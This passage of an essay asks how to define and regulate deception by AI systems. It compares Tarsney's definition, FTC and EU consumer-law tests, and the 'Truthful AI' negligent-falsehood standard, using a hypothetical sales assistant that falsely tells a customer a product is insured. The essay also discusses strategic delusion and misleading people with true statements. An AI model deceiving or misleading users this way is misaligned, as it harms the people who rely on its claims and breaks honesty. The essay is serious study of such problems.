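To apply the definition to one person, we need to know what she thought before the conversation, what she thinks after it, and what she would endorse on reflection. There may be no fact about any of these.

Suppose Ana's credence that the product was insured already varied with her mood before she met the assistant. It was 0.8 in the mornings and 0.2 in the evenings. The assistant leaves her with a steady 0.7. Her credence on reflection would be 0.02, so she has moved away from her reflective view compared with her evenings, but towards it compared with her mornings. The divided Ana raises the same problem, except that her credence varies after she meets the assistant instead of before. If she starts at a steady 0.5, she moves away from her reflective view whenever she has the assistant's page open and towards it whenever she reads the evening paper.

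It is easy to predict what Ana would believe on reflection when a public register settles the question, but much harder to predict whether she would conclude that the bank is well run. She might end up with a credence of 0.8 if she read the optimistic analysts first, and 0.4 if she read the pessimistic ones first. Tarsney's conditions don't specify the order. If the assistant raises her credence from 0.5 to 0.6, it moves her closer to 0.8 but further from 0.4. Ana will probably never spend a week reading analysts' reports, so there may be no fact about which she would have read first.

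The word "endorse" is also ambiguous. Tarsney explains that a better-informed Ana should endorse the belief as rational or appropriate for her actual circumstances. She would know that the product is uninsured, but she might still think a credence of 0.7 was reasonable for someone who had only the assistant's word to go on. If she endorses that credence, the assistant led her to the belief she endorses. Tarsney expects that what people endorse will usually match what they would believe under semi-ideal conditions, so he presumably has 0.02 in mind, but the wording allows either number.

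Often this indeterminacy doesn't matter. If Ana's credence was between 0.4 and 0.6 before the conversation, is between 0.65 and 0.75 after it, and would be below 0.05 on reflection, then the assistant moved her the wrong way whichever exact numbers we pick. Tarsney's definition gives a clear verdict despite a good deal of vagueness when the public evidence is one-sided and the effect is large. It gives no clear verdict when the effect is small, the evidence is mixed, or the person was divided to begin with.

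The definition also has a gap unrelated to indeterminate belief. Suppose the product's insurance has lapsed, but every public record is out of date and only the assistant knows. On reflection, Ana would conclude from the records that the product is insured. The assistant's false assurance moves her towards the belief she would endorse, so it doesn't count as deception under the definition, but telling her the truth might. The definition would avoid this problem if it counted what the assistant knows as available information.

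Tarsney thinks the most straightforward way to assess an AI system would be to measure all three states directly, for many people and many questions. But he calls this "not remotely realistic to do at scale", because assessing one model would take thousands of hours of people's time and developers can easily turn one model into many variants. He would have "defensive systems", AI systems trained to comment on what other systems tell people, do much of the work. To train one, researchers could find out what people conclude after sustained inquiry and reward it for comments that move other people's views toward those conclusions.

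His pessimism applies mainly to the reflective stage. The large studies of AI persuasion show that measuring people before and after a conversation is feasible. Getting 200 people to spend four hours on each of ten questions would take 8,000 hours. Evaluators could reuse the results for other models as long as the questions and the public evidence stayed the same, but customers ask other questions too.

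### A reasonable customer

Consumer protection agencies can judge a seller without examining any particular customer's mind. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, explained its approach in the FTC Policy Statement on Deception (1983). It finds deception if three conditions hold:

- A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead the consumer.
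- The consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

The FTC was still using this three-part test in July 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026).

Ana's case is easy under this test. The assistant made a false express claim, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. The FTC asks whether a practice is likely to mislead people, so it wouldn't have to show that anyone was deceived or know why Ana deposited only half her money.

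The reasonable consumer matters more when a message is open to interpretation. In a 1963 decision, which it still quoted twenty years later, the FTC observed that a few people may think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, and that a baker isn't liable for their mistake. But a seller can still be liable when most people understood the message correctly. Misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is enough, and if a message has two reasonable meanings, one of them false, the seller is liable for the false one. If the seller aims at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. It would judge an advertisement for a cancer cure by its effect on an ordinary terminally ill person, and a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know.

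The FTC often decides what an advertisement implies by reading it. When that isn't enough, it looks for outside evidence, such as expert opinion, consumer testimony, surveys, and copy tests, in which researchers show people the advertisement and ask what they took from it. In one case, the FTC's own lawyers alleged that a company selling unmarked craft goods in Alaska led buyers to think that Alaska Natives had made them there by hand. The FTC dismissed the complaint because its lawyers hadn't shown that buyers assumed this, and it wouldn't infer it from looking at the goods.

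A survey could estimate how often the assistant's true statement that a licensed bank provides the product leads people to a false interpretation. Suppose 18 percent of people who read a message containing the statement take the message to mean that the product is insured, compared with 6 percent of people who read the same message without it. The statement then produces the false interpretation in about 12 people in 100. The FTC's policy gives no percentage for a significant minority, so whether 12 in 100 qualifies is a matter of judgment.

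*Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, uses the "average consumer" as a standard. It is still in force, and Schebesta and Purnhagen found in *Island or Ocean* that it is the only EU law using that phrase that has produced much case law. Under Article 5, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. Article 6, on misleading actions, covers false information and correct information presented in a way that is likely to deceive the average consumer. In both cases, the practice must also be likely to lead the consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

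In the Directive's preamble, the European Parliament and Council say the average consumer test "is not a statistical test". National courts must use their own judgment to work out the typical reaction. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 1998, in a case about eggs sold as "six-grain" although the six cereals made up only 60 percent of the hens' feed. It described the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A national court that found the question difficult could order an opinion poll but didn't have to.

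Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The decision must be one they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Ana would not otherwise have deposited anything, though a lawyer could dispute whether half her savings is enough for significant harm. The Act doesn't require a finding about whether she believed the product was insured, but it does require a finding that the assistant impaired her ability to make an informed decision, which depends on what she knew and how she reasoned.

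### Does the reasonable customer have definite beliefs?

An imagined person has only the features her description states or implies. If a novelist never mentions a character's blood group, there is no fact about what it is. Courts describe the average consumer as observant and circumspect, but that description doesn't determine whether her credence that a product is insured would be 0.7 or 0.95 after a sales assistant told her it was.

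A careful customer might well do what Ana did, depositing half her money and asking her brother to check. If it is indeterminate whether Ana believes the product is insured, it is just as indeterminate whether the reasonable customer would believe it. Replacing Ana with someone reasonable removes her quirks but not the middling confidence that makes her case unclear, because that confidence is a reasonable response to a salesperson.

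We could use a survey to make the imagined customer more definite, taking her reaction to be whatever some fixed share of respondents reported. The result would depend on how the question was worded, as it does in any test of belief.

These tests work as well as they do partly because the central question is usually how the consumer interpreted a claim. The FTC asks whether the consumer's "interpretation or reaction is reasonable". A customer can understand an assistant's claim that a product is insured without believing it. There is usually a clear answer about what she took a plain sentence to mean, even when there is none about whether she believed it. Researchers can also survey people about what an advertisement claims without asking whether they accept the claim.

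This solution assumes that reasonable people generally believe what sellers tell them, or at least rely on it. Everyone accepts an exception for puffery, exaggerated praise that ordinary customers don't take seriously. But whether a statement is puffery or a factual claim depends on how seriously customers take it. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", and the FTC decided the phrase would lead people to give more credence to the company's other exaggerated claims. Some buyers presumably half believed the phrase, as people do with advertisements, so the FTC still had to judge how much credence was too much.

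Hidden motives are harder to handle this way, because there may be no sentence to interpret. In July 2026 the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which covers companies that secretly steer their AI systems towards ideological goals. The FTC argues that this may go against what consumers reasonably expect. The law firm Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that, in the FTC's view, users expect AI systems to aim at truth and accuracy, and that companies can change this expectation by clearly and repeatedly disclosing their other aims.

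An expectation of accuracy is also a belief, and it can be as unsettled as any other. Many people would agree that chatbots make things up and still copy a chatbot's answer without checking it. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the proposal identifies no deceived consumer. The FTC's 1983 policy has never required it to identify one, but without one, or a survey, the claim about what users expect rests mostly on the agency's own judgment.

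A judge's decision settles a case even when nothing about the customer determined the answer. But a legal standard that relies on judges isn't a crisp definition, because it doesn't determine whether an exchange was deceptive until someone rules on it. Two courts could study the same advertisement and poll and disagree about the average consumer. Since the test isn't statistical, there may be no further fact to show which court was wrong.

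### Judging the assistant's words

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard for AI systems that ignores how any particular listener reacts. Evans and colleagues considered a rule against damaging falsehoods but rejected it as a starting point, because evaluators would have to trace a statement's effects far beyond the conversation and could miss people whom a system harmed indirectly or deceived without their ever realising it.

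"Truthful AI" proposes requiring systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Evaluators would consider what information the system had, how well current AI understands the subject, and how much certainty the subject requires. They would not ask why the system made the statement.

The assistant clearly broke this rule when it told Ana that the product was insured, since its own data showed otherwise. The verdict is the same for the uncertain Ana, the divided Ana, the lawyer who knew the truth, and Otto, who had no money to deposit. To reach it, an auditor needs only the transcript, the facts about the product, and the information the assistant had. Once the evaluators had fixed an exact limit for "unacceptably likely", anyone trying to prove that an assistant never breaks the rule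 would have a winning condition that doesn't depend on anybody's belief.

An honesty rule would forbid an assistant from asserting anything it represents as false. Ana's assistant broke that rule too, but Evans and colleagues think honesty isn't enough. Suppose a company rewards its assistant for sales and penalises it whenever its words conflict with its internal states. The assistant might learn to represent every product as insured, and it could then honestly give false assurances. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion". They add that future systems may have many connected parts, like a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats what other employees know to be false. No part of such a system would have to say anything it believes to be false. A developer who wanted to avoid the rule could also build a system whose beliefs nobody could identify.

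A truthfulness rule handles these cases better, because evaluators compare the statement with the facts. It is less helpful when nobody knows the answer. On contested questions, such as what minimum wages do to unemployment, Evans and colleagues would penalise overconfident statements and allow suitably cautious ones. They would let an AI system suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. So the assistant might be allowed to tell Ana, "My impression is that this product is insured, but the official register doesn't list it." Evans and colleagues recognise that caveats may not protect some users from a very skilled deceiver.

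Negligent falsehood is still not a definition of deception. Viktor takes sales talk to mean its opposite, so when the assistant tells him that an uninsured product is insured, it states a negligent falsehood but leaves him better informed. As with lying, whether the assistant broke the rule doesn't depend on whether the listener believes the statement. This helps an auditor, but it departs from what "deceive" means.

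The rule also depends partly on what people believe. Suppose the assistant had called the deposit "guaranteed". Whether that is false depends on what the word means to savers, which depends on how they use it and what they expect when they hear it. But this is a fact about savers as a group, and they can share an understanding of the word even if some of them are unsure about a particular product.

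Falsehoods are worth forbidding because listeners often believe them or act on them, so the reason for the rule also involves belief. Evans and colleagues point out that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, stated many falsehoods but usually did little harm, partly because it was wrong so often that most people knew not to trust it. The reason for the rule has to hold on average, and it can do so even if there is no fact about what Ana believes. The FTC reasons similarly when it treats an advertisement with no reasonable basis as deceptive. Most factual claims imply that the advertiser has grounds for them, so a customer who relies on a groundless claim is acting under a false impression.

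### Misleading people with the truth

The main objection to judging only the truth of an assistant's statements is that true statements can mislead. Tarsney gives the example of a politician who says some people may have to pay higher taxes under her plan, knowing that everyone will. A car manufacturer might advertise a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. The assistant could mislead Ana in the same way by mentioning the bank's licence but not the insurance.

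Evans and colleagues agree that AI systems should avoid misleading people with true statements. They call this part of "broad" truthfulness, which they consider too vague to enforce. They propose letting users ask follow-up questions instead, which they call truthfulness amplification. If Ana worried that the assistant was leaving something out, she could ask whether she would change her mind significantly after researching the product for a day. She could also ask whether an independent firm of auditors, with a public record of past decisions, would judge that the assistant had misled her in the last few minutes. A false answer to either question could be a negligent falsehood, so a truthful assistant would have to warn her or decline to answer. Evans and colleagues hope people would distrust an assistant that declined.

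Tarsney thinks this is a useful idea but not a reliable safeguard, and he notes that Evans and colleagues don't claim that it is one. People who receive an advertisement or a political message often have no chance to ask questions. A capable system could discourage the right questions by winning undeserved trust, or find answers that mislead without being clearly false. And some users won't think to ask. This last problem is especially damaging because the customers most misled by the remark about the licence have the least reason to ask about insurance. Even Ana, who still had doubts, asked her brother instead of the assistant.

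The follow-up questions also reintroduce the beliefs that the truthfulness rule left out. Whether Ana would change her mind after a day's research depends on what she thinks now and what she would think then, two of the three states Tarsney's definition compares. If her credence would fall from 0.7 to 0.02, the answer "no" is plainly false. But if she is in between believing and not believing that the bank is well run, and the research would leave her slightly more doubtful, there may be no fact about whether she would change her mind. The assistant could then answer "no" without stating a clear falsehood.

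Asking how the auditors would rule avoids this if their past decisions make the answer clear. But the auditors themselves can't use that question to decide whether the assistant misled Ana. They need their own standard, and if they want it to cover true statements, it will have to refer to what Ana believes, what she would believe on reflection, or what a reasonable customer would conclude from the conversation.
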